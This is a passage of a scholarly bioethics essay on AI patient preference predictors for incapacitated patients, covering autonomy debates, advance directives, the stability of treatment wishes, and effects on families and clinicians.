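Jardas and colleagues answer that a predictor treats age as evidence of the patient's wish, not as a reason for the treatment. They imagine a game show in which you win a million dollars if your spouse correctly guesses all your treatment preferences, and they argue that most people would want their spouse to use whatever method worked best. That is probably true, but the prize is only money, and people may care more about the method when their family is deciding whether they live.

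Starke and Jox's standard would rule out many human surrogates. An estranged brother may know less about S's reasons than her emails reveal, and a doctor who decides for an unrepresented patient may never have spoken with him. Starke and Jox themselves warn against double standards.

Their claim about autonomous agents is weaker. An advance directive isn't an autonomous agent either, but doctors can respect a patient by following one, and they might do the same by following a prediction. Starke and Jox expect that nobody will feel able to overrule a P4 once it has proved more accurate than relatives, so they doubt that doctors and relatives would still be making the decisions. That may turn out to be true, but it is a claim about human behavior that researchers could test.

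### Patients who object to the method

Mainz objects that patients may also have preferences about how others decide for them, including how others work out what the patients want. Mainz considers this a reason against using a patient preference predictor (PPP), though perhaps not a decisive one.

Jardas and colleagues discuss the case of Tilquin, who is unconscious after a car accident. She was not proud of her birthplace and didn't want anyone to consider it when making decisions for her. The patient preference predictor (PPP) has a 75% chance of identifying the treatment she would want if her surrogate reveals her birthplace, and a 55% chance otherwise. They think respect for Tilquin's autonomy favors the more accurate prediction, and that her surrogate has to weigh this against her wish not to have her birthplace considered. They don't count that wish as a matter of autonomy, because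 it concerns her surrogate's reasoning, which isn't something that happens to her as a breathing tube would be.

That view of autonomy seems too narrow. A woman who appoints her sister as surrogate has made a decision about her own life, even if her brother would predict her wishes more accurately. Tilquin's instruction is a similar decision, and her surrogate should normally follow it.

Few people seem to object to predictors in principle. In a survey that Jardas and colleagues cite, nearly 80% of respondents would want a PPP to help with decisions about them if it made surrogates more accurate, and 15% would not want one at all. Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could predict a patient's preferences about the method as well as about treatment. But this wouldn't help someone who objects to the P4 itself, because doctors would have to build one to discover the objection. Relying on relatives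 raises the same problem for the 7% of respondents who didn't want their family involved.

### Can anyone else exercise a patient's autonomy?

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that autonomy means making one's own choices, so nobody can meaningfully respect the autonomy of a patient who can no longer choose, even by giving her the treatment she would have wanted. Earp's group and many of its critics assume that her autonomy can still be respected.

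*Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs Annoni's placebo argument. A doctor secretly gives a placebo to a patient who has capacity, reasonably assuming that she would prefer it. If acting on a person's presumed values were enough to respect her autonomy, the doctor would have respected hers. But the doctor deceived her, so Annoni concludes that respect also requires her own explicit and specific consent.

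Earp and colleagues reply that respect requires different things in different circumstances. The doctor who gave the placebo took away a choice the patient could have made herself, whereas using a prediction doesn't take a choice away from S, because she can't make one. For patients like S, they would follow an advance directive if there is one, and otherwise the values the patient held while she had capacity. They add that medicine already accepts many decisions made without specific consent at the time, such as emergency treatment for unconscious patients, research on donated samples under broad consent, and repeat prescriptions.

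This answers the placebo argument but doesn't show that satisfying S's preference respects her autonomy. Someone who signs a directive or donates samples has made a choice, even if a very general one, but S made no choice about tube feeding. Doctors can also justify treating an unconscious stranger by the need to save a life, without appealing to autonomy. It seems more accurate to say that following a directive carries out a patient's decision, while following a prediction serves her values.

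This dispute is more about why a prediction matters than about whether doctors may use one. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni accepts that a P4 could be justified because it might honor a patient's unique identity and relieve surrogates of some of their burden. Annoni continued the exchange in *Autonomy, self-determination and substitute judgement* (2025).

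Annoni's conclusion applies to relatives too, and Annoni says it should change how medicine understands and justifies substituted judgment in general. Benzinger and colleagues, who surveyed German doctors for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, distinguish two conceptions of autonomy. If autonomy is sovereignty, the ability to weigh the options and decide for oneself, neither an algorithm nor a relative can restore it. If it is authenticity, a match between decisions and the patient's preferences, an accurate predictor can help.

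### Avoiding the thought of death

Predictors might also affect the autonomy of people who still have capacity. In *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, Daus (2025) argues that autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people work out which of their preferences matter most. Following the philosophers Kierkegaard and Heidegger, Daus thinks that facing their own deaths helps people do this. Writing an advance directive is one way to face death, because a healthy person has to consider which activities she would have to lose before she would want treatment to stop. Daus fears that people would tick a box authorizing a P4 instead. Relatives who relied on its answer might also miss a chance to think about their own deaths.

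Earp and colleagues consider it an advantage that a P4 could ease the psychological burden of such decisions, while Daus thinks some of that burden is worth bearing. But most people never write a directive, so a P4 could replace that exercise only for the minority who would have written one. A P4 might even encourage reflection. Earp and colleagues report Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that it could draft a directive for the person to approve or edit. Someone who reads in her draft that she would accept years of dependence may realize that she disagrees, though others may sign without reading it.

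The argument about relatives is harder to accept. S's husband may learn something from struggling with the decision, but that can't justify giving S a treatment she wouldn't have wanted. If the problem with relying on a P4 is that it lets patients avoid thinking about death, then appointing a trusted relative and leaving everything to him has the same problem.

### The patient's choice or the patient's values?

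Developers have to decide whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits his values and commitments. Schwan raises this question in a commentary that Earp and colleagues discuss in their 2026 paper. For example, a patient might have wanted to get better but been unable to consent to intravenous medication, while he had capacity, because of a morbid fear of needles. He would probably refuse again if doctors could ask him now. Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan that predictors should follow the patient's deeper values, so doctors shouldn't withhold the medication just because of the phobia.

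This concedes more than it seems to, because substituted judgment normally requires a surrogate to choose what the patient would have chosen. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) write in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* that most clinical ethicists have at some point asked what a patient would say if they could talk to him right now; the man with the phobia would say no.

His case is easy because nearly everyone, probably including him, would see the fear as an obstacle. Suppose S had always dreaded depending on other people. Her husband might call that one of her deepest values, while her parents might call it a fear she would have overcome. A P4 designed to predict her values would have to treat the dread as one or the other. Doctors might also be tempted to dismiss any predicted refusal they disagreed with as irrational. They would then have more power over S than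 over a patient with capacity, whose refusal they would normally have to accept even if it came from fear.

A reasonable safeguard would be to set aside a predicted choice only if there is evidence that the patient saw the feeling behind it as an obstacle. For the man with the phobia, that evidence might be that he had asked for numbing cream or started therapy. S's dread of dependence would count as one of her values unless she had said she wanted to be rid of it.

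The concession also complicates the accuracy figures, because researchers score predictors against what people say they would choose. Suppose 10 out of 100 people give an answer that comes from fear and conflicts with their values. A predictor that matched all 100 answers would score 100% but would be wrong about the values of those 10. Relatives who predicted each person's choice from a perfect understanding of their values would score only 90%. Some of the mistakes counted in studies of surrogates may be of this kind, but nobody knows how many. Researchers could find out by also asking people whether, if fear made them refuse a treatment, they would want their doctors to go ahead.

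### Predictions as evidence of best interests

In substituted judgment, the prediction stands in for the patient's own decision. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using it instead under the best interests standard, which applies when nobody can establish what the patient wanted. They argue that predicted preferences could make best-interests decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, even if impersonal data had no place in substituted judgment. Because such decisions are common in intensive care, the researchers see this use as a "safe harbour", a relatively uncontroversial setting where developers could improve predictors enough to answer the open technical questions.

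Group statistics are much easier to defend for this purpose. To judge whether three more months on a ventilator would be good for a patient whose values nobody knows, doctors need some idea of what those months are worth to people like him. A survey can help with that without anyone claiming to know what he would have chosen.

The change of purpose can also change the recommendation. Suppose 60 out of 100 similar patients would mildly prefer to stop treatment, and 40 would strongly prefer to continue. If the aim is to match the patient's most likely choice, doctors should stop. But if continuing matters three times as much to the 40 as stopping does to the 60, the case for continuing is stronger, by 120 to 60. Doctors who knew nothing else about a patient would then serve his interests better, on average, by continuing. To make this calculation, developers would need to know how strongly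 people feel, which Rid and Wendler's survey would measure, and to compare the strength of different people's feelings, which is difficult.

For S, the new purpose might make little practical difference. If most women like her would not want tube feeding, doctors could withdraw it because she would probably have refused it or because it is probably not in her interests. If she was an exception, they would make the same mistake either way. But with the new purpose, her family would at least know that the doctors were not claiming to speak for her.

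A more serious problem is that preferences can be poor evidence of interests. Because healthy people underestimate how well they would cope with a disability, a survey of them might wrongly predict that a paralyzed man would refuse a ventilator. If doctors used the same survey as evidence of his best interests, they could conclude that his life is not worth prolonging. His family could challenge the prediction by describing what he was like, but that would less directly address a judgment about whether such a life is worth living.

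Using predictors for patients whose wishes nobody knows may also be less safe than Weissglass and colleagues suggest. Many of these patients are unrepresented, so developers would be trying out their predictors on people with no relatives to notice a mistake. It would be better to start with patients whose relatives are present but don't know what the patient would have wanted. Those relatives could at least tell the doctors if a recommendation seemed wrong for the person they knew.

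## When should a stated wish outweigh an inferred one?

A patient, like her relatives, may contradict a prediction, either in a directive she wrote years ago or in what she says and does now. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* defends the usual ranking in medical ethics, which puts a wish the patient stated in advance first, her presumed wish second and her best interests last. A predictor can help only with identifying her presumed wish, however accurate it is.

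The paper gives two reasons for putting the stated wish first. The first is that a directive is direct evidence of a wish the patient really formed, whereas a prediction is indirect evidence of one she may never have formed. The second is that a directive is also a decision. The paper quotes the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who call a directive "performative" because signing one is an act, like making a promise. The first reason weakens with time, because last month's emails may be better evidence than a ten-year-old document. The second does not depend on how well the document still predicts her wishes.

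### How long do treatment wishes last?

The most reassuring figures come from a Dutch study, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), which followed 5,726 people who had advance directives. Most belonged to a right-to-die society, and the rest to a Christian patients' association. In each of four surveys during the six-year study, 97% or 98% of those who had recently fallen ill, lost someone close or gone through another major event said their views on the end of life were the same or stronger.

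Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) come close to the opposite conclusion in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*. They reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or treatment wishes at least once.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in method. The Dutch researchers asked people whether they had changed their minds, and someone whose views have drifted may not have noticed. Murali and colleagues counted any change between one interview and the next, so more interviews mean more chances to find one. Suppose every patient has a settled view but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. Then 18% of patients would appear to change their minds over two interviews, and 52% would over seven, the most in any of the studies (1 − 0.9⁷ − 0.1⁷). The review therefore doesn't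 show that half of all directives are out of date.

Knowing how many people would give the same answer later is more useful. In *The stability of treatment preferences among patients*, 81% of 104 people with advanced cancer still had the same preference after a month. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment*, a Spanish study, the figure was 86%, and a new illness or the death of a relative made a change more likely. Stability also depends on the subject. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people for 24 weeks. Over that time, 86% of them kept giving the same importance to comfort, but only 61% kept giving the same importance to extending life. As a directive gets older, it may therefore be least reliable on whether to extend life, which is the question that matters most for CPR.

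All of these figures could be wrong for the patients who most need them. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) found little research on people over 80 or people from ethnic minorities.

### The frozen self

Ahmad calls treating outdated values as current ones the "frozen self" error. In Ahmad's example, a patient at first chooses aggressive treatment but comes to prefer comfort as the illness progresses. A directive can lead to the same error, but it is usually dated. A P4 might learn from fifteen years of messages and give a single answer, and nobody could tell which period of the patient's life that answer reflected.

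Developers could give old messages less weight, for example by halving a message's weight every two years. A six-year-old message would then have one eighth the weight of a new one. But if a patient wrote 40 messages in favor of aggressive treatment six years ago and four against it this month, the old messages would still outweigh the new ones by 5 to 4. Reducing the weights faster would fix this, but it might make the prediction depend too much on her latest mood. Murali and colleagues found that patients' wishes shift with their emotional state and their understanding of the prognosis.

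Ahmad proposes instead that systems record when a patient expressed each value, and let patients or their surrogates regularly review, update or withdraw the data. This is better because the patient can say whether a change is real. But it stops working when she loses capacity, and the model is then as fixed as an advance directive.

### When newer data contradict the directive

Earp and colleagues point out that a P4 could use data from a patient's last weeks, while her directive may be years old. Suppose a woman refused ventilation in a directive at 65. She is now 72 and unconscious. Her recent messages are full of plans with her grandchildren, and a P4 predicts she would accept a ventilator.

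If 85% of people still agree with a directive of that age, the odds that she still agrees with hers are 17 to 3. Suppose the P4 is right 70% of the time, whether or not a person has changed her mind. A prediction that contradicts her directive then lowers the odds to 51 to 21, which still leaves a 71% chance that she stands by her refusal. The P4 would have to be more than 85% accurate, and so more reliable than the directive, to make a change of mind more likely than not.

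But doctors who treated the directive purely as evidence might ventilate her anyway. If wrongly withholding a ventilator is four times as bad as wrongly using one, they should withhold it only when they are at least 80% sure she would refuse. The directive alone makes them 85% sure, and the prediction brings that down to 71%. A fairly weak predictor could therefore overturn a written refusal.

I think the best argument for Buchanan and Brock's view is that doctors don't override a conscious patient's refusal just because she has a 29% chance of regretting it, so a predicted change of mind shouldn't cancel her written refusal either. Something she said or did might cancel it. For example, if she had emailed her sister that she would take the ventilator now and must rewrite her directive, she would have withdrawn her refusal in substance, even if she never changed the document. The P4's prediction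 is a good reason to search for an email like that.

### Margo

Sometimes the evidence against a stated wish is how the patient seems now. The best-known case is Margo, whom the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*. Margo was a real woman with dementia who seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin imagined that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia that a course of antibiotic pills would probably cure.

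Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes two kinds of interest, which Bae illustrates with golf in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*. A casual player has an experiential interest in golf. He enjoys it, but people who don't care for it aren't making a mistake. Critical interests concern what makes a life go well as a whole, and people are worse off when these go unmet. Margo still enjoys some experiences, but Dworkin thinks she can no longer judge her life as a whole. Her earlier judgment therefore still determines her critical interests, which usually matter more than her pleasures.

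Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten the deaths of patients who can still enjoy and take part in their lives. Dresser also objects that Margo could not have known what her life with dementia would be like, and there is some evidence for this. *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning* found that negative images of dementia often influenced people's plans, and that several people who already had dementia pictured their future selves as helpless and insignificant. Those pictures may be wrong, as healthy people's expectations about disability often are.

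Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, challenges Dworkin's premise that Margo no longer has critical interests. A man who forgets his daughter's visits may still care about being kind to her, and not only because it feels pleasant. Hawkins makes the same point in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, writing that someone can lose the sense of having a whole life and still be able to value things. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* goes further and argues that respect for autonomy covers only desires a person has now. That seems too strong, because it would leave S, who may have no desires at all, with no wishes to respect.

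### Whose side does a predictor take?

The P4 that Earp and colleagues propose would favor Dworkin's position by design. They want it to identify the values a patient held when she was last autonomous, so developers would train it on what Margo wrote before her dementia. If she had dreaded the disease, it would predict that she would refuse the antibiotics. A model trained on what she does now, such as eating well and asking for another song, would probably predict the opposite. Both could be accurate, because one would predict her earlier wishes and the other her current ones, so accuracy tests can't show developers which wishes to model.

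Somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of data before combining them, and the combined result would hide that decision. It would be more honest to show the family two separate results, one for what Margo wanted before and one for what she seems to want now. Earp and colleagues say that staff should ask patients without capacity about their current attitudes, which may be clues to their earlier wishes or may deserve consideration in their own right.

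Predicting what the earlier self would want also raises a philosophical problem. Some theories hold that a person who has lost all important connections of memory and personality with her past no longer exists. On that view, a P4 would be reporting someone else's wishes. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, accepts that any theory of the rights of people with dementia must answer this objection, and argues that the person survives.

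Dworkin's case for following the earlier self is much weaker without a directive. If Margo had signed one, following it would at least carry out a decision she made. If she had signed nothing and doctors relied on a P4's prediction that she would have refused treatment, they would be letting a contented woman die without her ever having decided to refuse it. I don't think any level of accuracy would justify that when the treatment is a few pills and she shows every sign of wanting to live.

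Members of the public seem to have some sympathy with Dresser's view. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues gave 1,445 US adults a story in which a person states a treatment wish and later, with advanced Alzheimer's disease, expresses the opposite one. The person was a stranger, the participant's best friend or the participant. The table shows the share of participants who followed the later wish.

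| Person with dementia | Refused treatment before, wants it now | Wanted treatment before, refuses it now |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Best friend | 77% | 63% |
| Participant | 59% | 54% |

Most participants followed the later wish in every version, but they gave more weight to their own earlier wishes than to other people's. They were also less likely to think they would still be their "true self" than to think a stranger would.

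Part of the gap may come from the study's design, because the researchers assigned the stranger's first wish at random, while participants chose their own. Those who had just said they would refuse treatment probably had a lower opinion of life with dementia than the average participant did. Still, a daughter who sees that her mother is happy may want to overrule a directive that her mother would have insisted she follow.

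### The best interpretation of will and preferences

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty said that if nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences, not on what they consider her best interests. The committee also wants states to replace decisions made for disabled people with support that helps them make their own.

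Under this standard, decision-makers try to work out what the person wants, using her gestures, habits and moods as evidence, rather than what she would choose if she had capacity, as in substituted judgment. For Margo, an interpretation that ignored her evident enjoyment of life would be a poor one. But the treaty doesn't define "will" or "preferences", and one could argue that the directive expresses her will while her cheerfulness shows only her preferences. The standard therefore doesn't settle Dworkin and Dresser's dispute, which becomes a dispute about what the two terms mean.

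A P4 could contribute to an interpretation of a person's wishes if it pointed to things she had said or done. A PPP is harder to include, because what similar people want is not an interpretation of anything she expressed. No predictor should be used until "significant efforts" have been made to find out from the person herself.

### Patients who can still answer some questions

Decision-making capacity is rarely all or nothing. Pope (2023), in *Advance Directives*, notes that a patient may have it in the morning but not in the afternoon. If the cause is reversible, staff should try to restore capacity before anyone decides for the patient. For example, if an infection has made a man delirious and the decision about a feeding tube can wait three days, doctors should treat the infection and then ask him.

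Other patients need the question put to them in a different form. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists digital tools that could help, including visual aids for people with dementia and language models that simplify medical information within seconds. A woman who can't weigh the risks of a ventilator might still be able to use pictures to show that she is terrified of going back to hospital. Her doctors couldn't learn that from her old emails, although it doesn't settle the decision.

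A ready prediction could discourage staff from trying to ask the patient. A P4 might produce one in seconds, while finding a hearing aid, an interpreter or a calmer time of day could take hours. Suppose staff judge that 100 patients lack capacity, but 20 of them could answer with help. If staff rely on a predictor that is 70% accurate, it will be wrong for about six of those 20. Nobody has yet measured whether predictions discourage staff from asking, but it seems likely on a busy ward. Hospitals could reduce the risk by showing a prediction only after staff have recorded when and how they tried to ask.

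Staff would also have to avoid using the prediction to judge the patient's answer. If a man with moderate dementia slowly says that he doesn't want surgery and the P4 predicts that he does, the mismatch is no evidence that he misunderstood, since people with full capacity also make choices that surprise those who know them.

### Should the money go to asking people earlier?

In a commentary that Earp and colleagues discuss, Mertes argues that health systems should ask people in advance what they would want instead of building predictors. Mertes calls the P4 a detour and compares the advance directive to a "simple hammer" that would do the job more efficiently. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* makes a milder argument, accepting that predictors could help patients who left no instructions but raising the concern that enthusiasm for predictors will draw money and attention away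 from advance care planning.

Earp and colleagues reply that health systems have promoted planning for decades, but few people do it and the results have been mixed. They add that companies are already developing software that simulates individuals for other purposes, so a P4 might need little separate research and could be cheap to use once built.

The record of planning is a fair reason for doubt, but it mostly reflects booklets and conversations with overstretched staff. Among newer tools, one app simulates future states of health to help people decide what they could accept, and some hospital record systems prompt doctors to raise the subject. A review of web-based programs found that users were satisfied and that more of them documented their wishes, though another review found US planning apps limited in quality and scope. It would be inconsistent to expect rapid progress from P4s and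 none from these tools.

Murali and colleagues found that, in three randomized trials, advance care planning made no significant difference to how often patients' wishes changed. They conclude that planning should prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, rather than try to settle those decisions in advance. If wishes change that much, neither more directives nor a model based on what someone wrote last year will solve the problem of knowing what a patient would want now.

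The best use of the money probably depends on patients' age. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports that about a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lack capacity when doctors need a key treatment decision. Older people are in hospital far more often than young ones, so a conversation with an 80-year-old has a good chance of being useful. Very few 26-year-olds will ever be in S's position, and a hospital would have to question thousands of them to help one. Doctors could instead wait until patients had lost capacity and build a P4 only for the few who needed it.

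### Letting an AI ask the questions

Doctors often don't ask patients about their wishes, even when they clearly should. According to Northeastern Global News' *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care*, only 37% of seriously ill older adults report having discussed their goals and wishes with a physician, and on average the conversation happens about a month before death. Emergency physicians often have just four to ten minutes for each patient.

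Researchers at Northeastern University tested a voice assistant, built on a language model, that leads the conversation itself. In their 2026 pilot study, 49 of 55 emergency patients completed a conversation and 46 found the system acceptable. The researchers had to stop one conversation after the assistant invented a response that one of them described as "not very nice". They say they have since fixed the problem.

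The pilot offers some evidence that sick people will talk to a machine about dying. It had no comparison with a human interviewer, and the reported results don't show whether the assistant recorded wishes correctly or whether anyone's care changed. One serious failure in 55 conversations is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. An emergency department is also a difficult place to form lasting wishes, since patients there may be frightened or in pain. Still, a wish stated under those conditions is usually better evidence than none, and a doctor can go over it with the patient the next morning.

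### A draft for the person to correct

Ballantyne and Style suggest having a P4 draft a person's directive, an idea Milian and Bhattacharyya develop as a "P4-assisted living will". This would also involve asking the person. The model would answer the directive's questions, and she would correct its answers while she still had capacity, with her family's help if she wanted it. Once she signed it, doctors could follow her own decision instead of a prediction.

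This answers much of the criticism of P4s. It might also reach people who would never start from a blank form. Each correction would show developers where the model was wrong, which they can't learn from patients who have lost capacity.

People may approve a draft that contains mistakes. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* warns that AI tools may nudge users towards certain choices, oversimplify trade-offs or invent information. Suppose four of a draft's 20 answers are wrong and the person notices only two of the mistakes. Her directive will then contain two wishes she doesn't hold, and doctors will give them more authority than they would have given the prediction. As a precaution, she could answer five of the questions, chosen at random, before she sees the draft. If the model got two of the five wrong, she should answer the rest herself.

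The same model could help keep the directive up to date. Each year it could compare her recent messages with what she signed and prompt her to review anything that no longer seemed to fit, such as her refusal of a ventilator after a year of writing about her grandchildren. Even frequent mistakes need not do much harm, because she could say that she hasn't changed her mind.

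## How would a prediction affect families, clinicians and hospitals?

If a patient corrected and signed a draft that a P4 wrote, her family knows that she approved it. Relatives who have only a prediction may have to act on it within days without that assurance. AI surrogates are still at the research stage, so most of the evidence comes from asking people about a tool they have never used.

### What surrogates, patients and doctors say

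Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for an adult without capacity. The participants came from four hospitals in Atlanta, Philadelphia and Washington, and 14 were African American. A moderator explained the patient preference predictor (PPP), and participants rated the idea from 1 to 10. Twenty-one said they would support a PPP if it made surrogates more accurate, ten of them strongly.

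Several participants valued a prediction as a starting point, or as a reminder that their job was to work out what the patient wanted. One woman deciding for her husband of more than 60 years thought it might reassure people that "you're not alone in this mess".

But 24 of the 26 wanted surrogates to decide whether and how to use the prediction. Five feared that hospitals might use it to deny patients expensive care. Only one mentioned bias against minorities, although the paper's abstract lists it among the major themes.

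Patients seem to like the idea too. In the earlier survey of more than 1,100 patients at a Washington hospital, nearly 80% wanted a PPP used for them. But 45% called the PPP a bad idea when they first read about it. Support was higher after further questions had mentioned that it might spare their families stress or get them the treatment they wanted. Nobody has yet shown either benefit in practice.

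About 54% of patients wanted their family to see the prediction and then decide, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and only 7% wanted doctors to follow it over the family's objections. These answers suggest a milder conflict between patients and surrogates than the fundamental disagreement Howard and colleagues see. In their view, surrogates want authority over the process, while patients mostly care more about getting the right treatment than about sparing their families stress.

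Doctors are warier. Benzinger and colleagues surveyed 200 anesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*. Asked to describe risks in their own words, 146 mentioned dehumanization, 55 overreliance on the tool by doctors, and 46 wrong predictions. The benefits they mentioned most often were speed (122) and objectivity (88).

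A quick prediction may have drawbacks as well as advantages. One doctor feared losing the main benefit of an ethics consultation, which is that staff and relatives stop and ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient wants it.

A more recent survey, of 1,007 US adults in January 2026, covered AI in health care generally. It found that 42% were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52% in 2024 (Becker's, *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises*, 2026). Yet 25% said they use AI to compare treatments or help them choose one, according to Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), which commissioned the survey.

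In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of hospital advisory councils for patients and families rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. They agreed that AI has a role in health care (4.29) and firmly rejected letting it make treatment decisions on its own (1.38). Nearly all were white and most had degrees, so they don't represent patients in general. But the surrogates in Howard's interviews, a much more diverse group, also wanted AI to advise, not decide.

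### Relief or another burden?

Earp and colleagues hope that a P4 would make relatives feel less alone with the decision. On the GeriPal podcast in 2024, Wendler, one of the PPP's inventors, recalled a surrogate who felt as though a doctor had asked him whether he wanted to kill his father that day. A prediction might help a son in that position see that he is being asked what his father would have chosen.

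A prediction would probably comfort a relative more if it matched what he already believed. Suppose relatives are right 68% of the time, a predictor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question they would agree in 57% of cases (0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30), and the shared answer would be right in 83% of those cases, so agreement would be a good reason for him to feel reassured.

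In the other 43% of cases, where the relative and the predictor disagree, the predictor would be right 52% of the time. Those families would learn little except that they may be wrong. In practice, relatives and predictors probably share some errors, because both tend to assume the patient wants what most people want. They would then agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence of what the patient wants.

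*Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a family in this position. Ms. P has been on a ventilator for almost a week and her kidneys are failing. Her children doubt that dialysis would help her, but the algorithm recommends it, perhaps because of Facebook posts from three years ago. The children know their mother liked to seem happy to her friends, and they may have watched her decline since she wrote the posts. They have to decide whether to trust the posts or their own impression of her.

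Another critic, Rahimzadeh, worries that relatives who disagree with a P4 would feel a greater burden of proof. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors already expect families to give reasons when they disagree about treatment. Having to explain the disagreement might also help a relative notice that money or their own emotional needs are influencing them. Earp and colleagues accept that explaining could also be stressful, and want researchers to test this.

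The two disagreements differ more than the reply implies. When a doctor disagrees with Ms. P's daughter about dialysis, the argument is usually about medicine, which she expects the doctor to know better than she does. A P4's prediction would contradict her judgment of what her own mother would want. If she overrode it and her mother died badly, she might blame herself for years.

Howard and colleagues point out a related dilemma. Surrogates who feel sure of the patient's wishes find the decision less of a burden, but they are often wrong. A prediction that makes a mistaken daughter less sure could help her mother but make the decision harder for the daughter to bear.

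Nobody has measured how predictions affect relatives' distress, and trials of other kinds of support give reason for caution. Howard and colleagues cite an intensive care program of emotional support and frequent communication that families appreciated but that did not reduce their emotional burden. In another trial, meetings led by palliative care specialists did not reduce relatives' anxiety or depression and may have increased their symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

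Unlike those programs, a predictor offers information about the patient's likely wishes, and not knowing these is a major source of stress. But more information can also frighten people. In *Parents' Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology*, many parents of newborns who had needed hospital care longed for more certainty about what might go wrong, but some parents with medical training worried that AI predictions would add to the fear of parents who didn't understand them.

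A trial of AI surrogates should report relatives' distress separately for families whose view matched the prediction and families whose view did not. If the first group felt better and the second felt worse, the average might show no effect.

### Too much trust or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's answer too much weight. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues expect it here because a P4 would give a direct, numerical answer to people struggling with a painful choice. They also fear that a very accurate P4 would leave relatives and doctors unable to choose what they think is best for the patient. This second worry is an objection to substituted judgment itself.

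*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* provides the best evidence that an AI's recommendation can influence people. Participants chose for or against CPR before they saw the AI agent's recommendation and its reasons. The agent matched their choice in 56 of the 75 decisions (75%). In 9 of the 19 mismatches, the participant then agreed with the agent, which raised the reported agreement to 86.7%.

These people switched to the opposite recommendation almost half the time, even though they were judging their own wishes. Some may have found the reasons convincing, and others may have agreed out of politeness. There was also no comparison group that reconsidered without seeing a recommendation. Relatives might be easier to sway because they know less about the patient's wishes than the patient does, but researchers haven't tested this.

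Surrogates may also ignore a PPP, even one that is more accurate than they are. Five of the surrogates in Howard's interviews said they wouldn't need a PPP because they knew what the patient wanted, and six said they based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would want.

The effect of a prediction depends most on which relatives follow it. Suppose 100 relatives each decide for a different patient, and 20 of them once heard the patient say clearly what she wanted. Those 20 are right 95% of the time and the other 80 are right 61% of the time, while the predictor is right 70% of the time for both groups.

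| Who follows the predictor | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 68 |
| Everybody | 70 |
| Only the 80 who never heard a clear statement | 75 |
| Only the 20 who did | 63 |

In the last row, a predictor that is more accurate than the average relative makes decisions worse. This could happen if the 20 were conscientious people who doubted their memories, and the 80 were confident without good reason. Doctors could reduce the risk by asking relatives what the patient said, and when, instead of how confident they feel.

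### Imitating the patient's voice

The Hospitalist describes a man dying of colon cancer whose wife said she would miss asking him questions. He thought of recording his voice so that AI could answer for him after he died. A company now sells a similar service to help people grieve.

The same technology could let S's husband hear her voice asking him to stop the tube feeding. The voice would add no evidence to a written estimate that she had a 60% chance of wanting this. But if he disagreed with the model, he might feel that he was refusing his wife. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* cites research suggesting that an AI agent's emotional framing and style of communication sway non-experts in particular. Nobody seems to have tested this on relatives deciding about life support.

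A voice is also a poor way to express uncertainty. Suppose the model answers "stop" 60% of the time and "continue" 40% of the time. If S's husband, mother and father each asked once, there would be a 72% chance that they wouldn't all hear the same answer (1 − 0.6³ − 0.4³). Developers could make the model always give the more likely answer, but then the voice would sound certain about something S may never have considered.

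Brender, a hospital doctor, and two colleagues have suggested using AI to search a patient's recorded conversations with doctors and play back the relevant parts. Hearing these recordings could be as upsetting as hearing a prediction in an imitation of the patient's voice, but she actually said the words, and her family can check when and why. Hospitals should use the patient's voice only when playing real recordings, and present predictions as estimates about her.

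### Who saves money when treatment stops?

The surrogates who feared that a predictor would be used to deny care had good reason, because an insurer usually saves money when expensive treatment stops. A hospital paid a fixed amount for each admission loses money on every extra day in intensive care, while one that charges for each service may gain. GeriPal's summary of the ethical issues includes the motives of for-profit health systems that run private algorithms.

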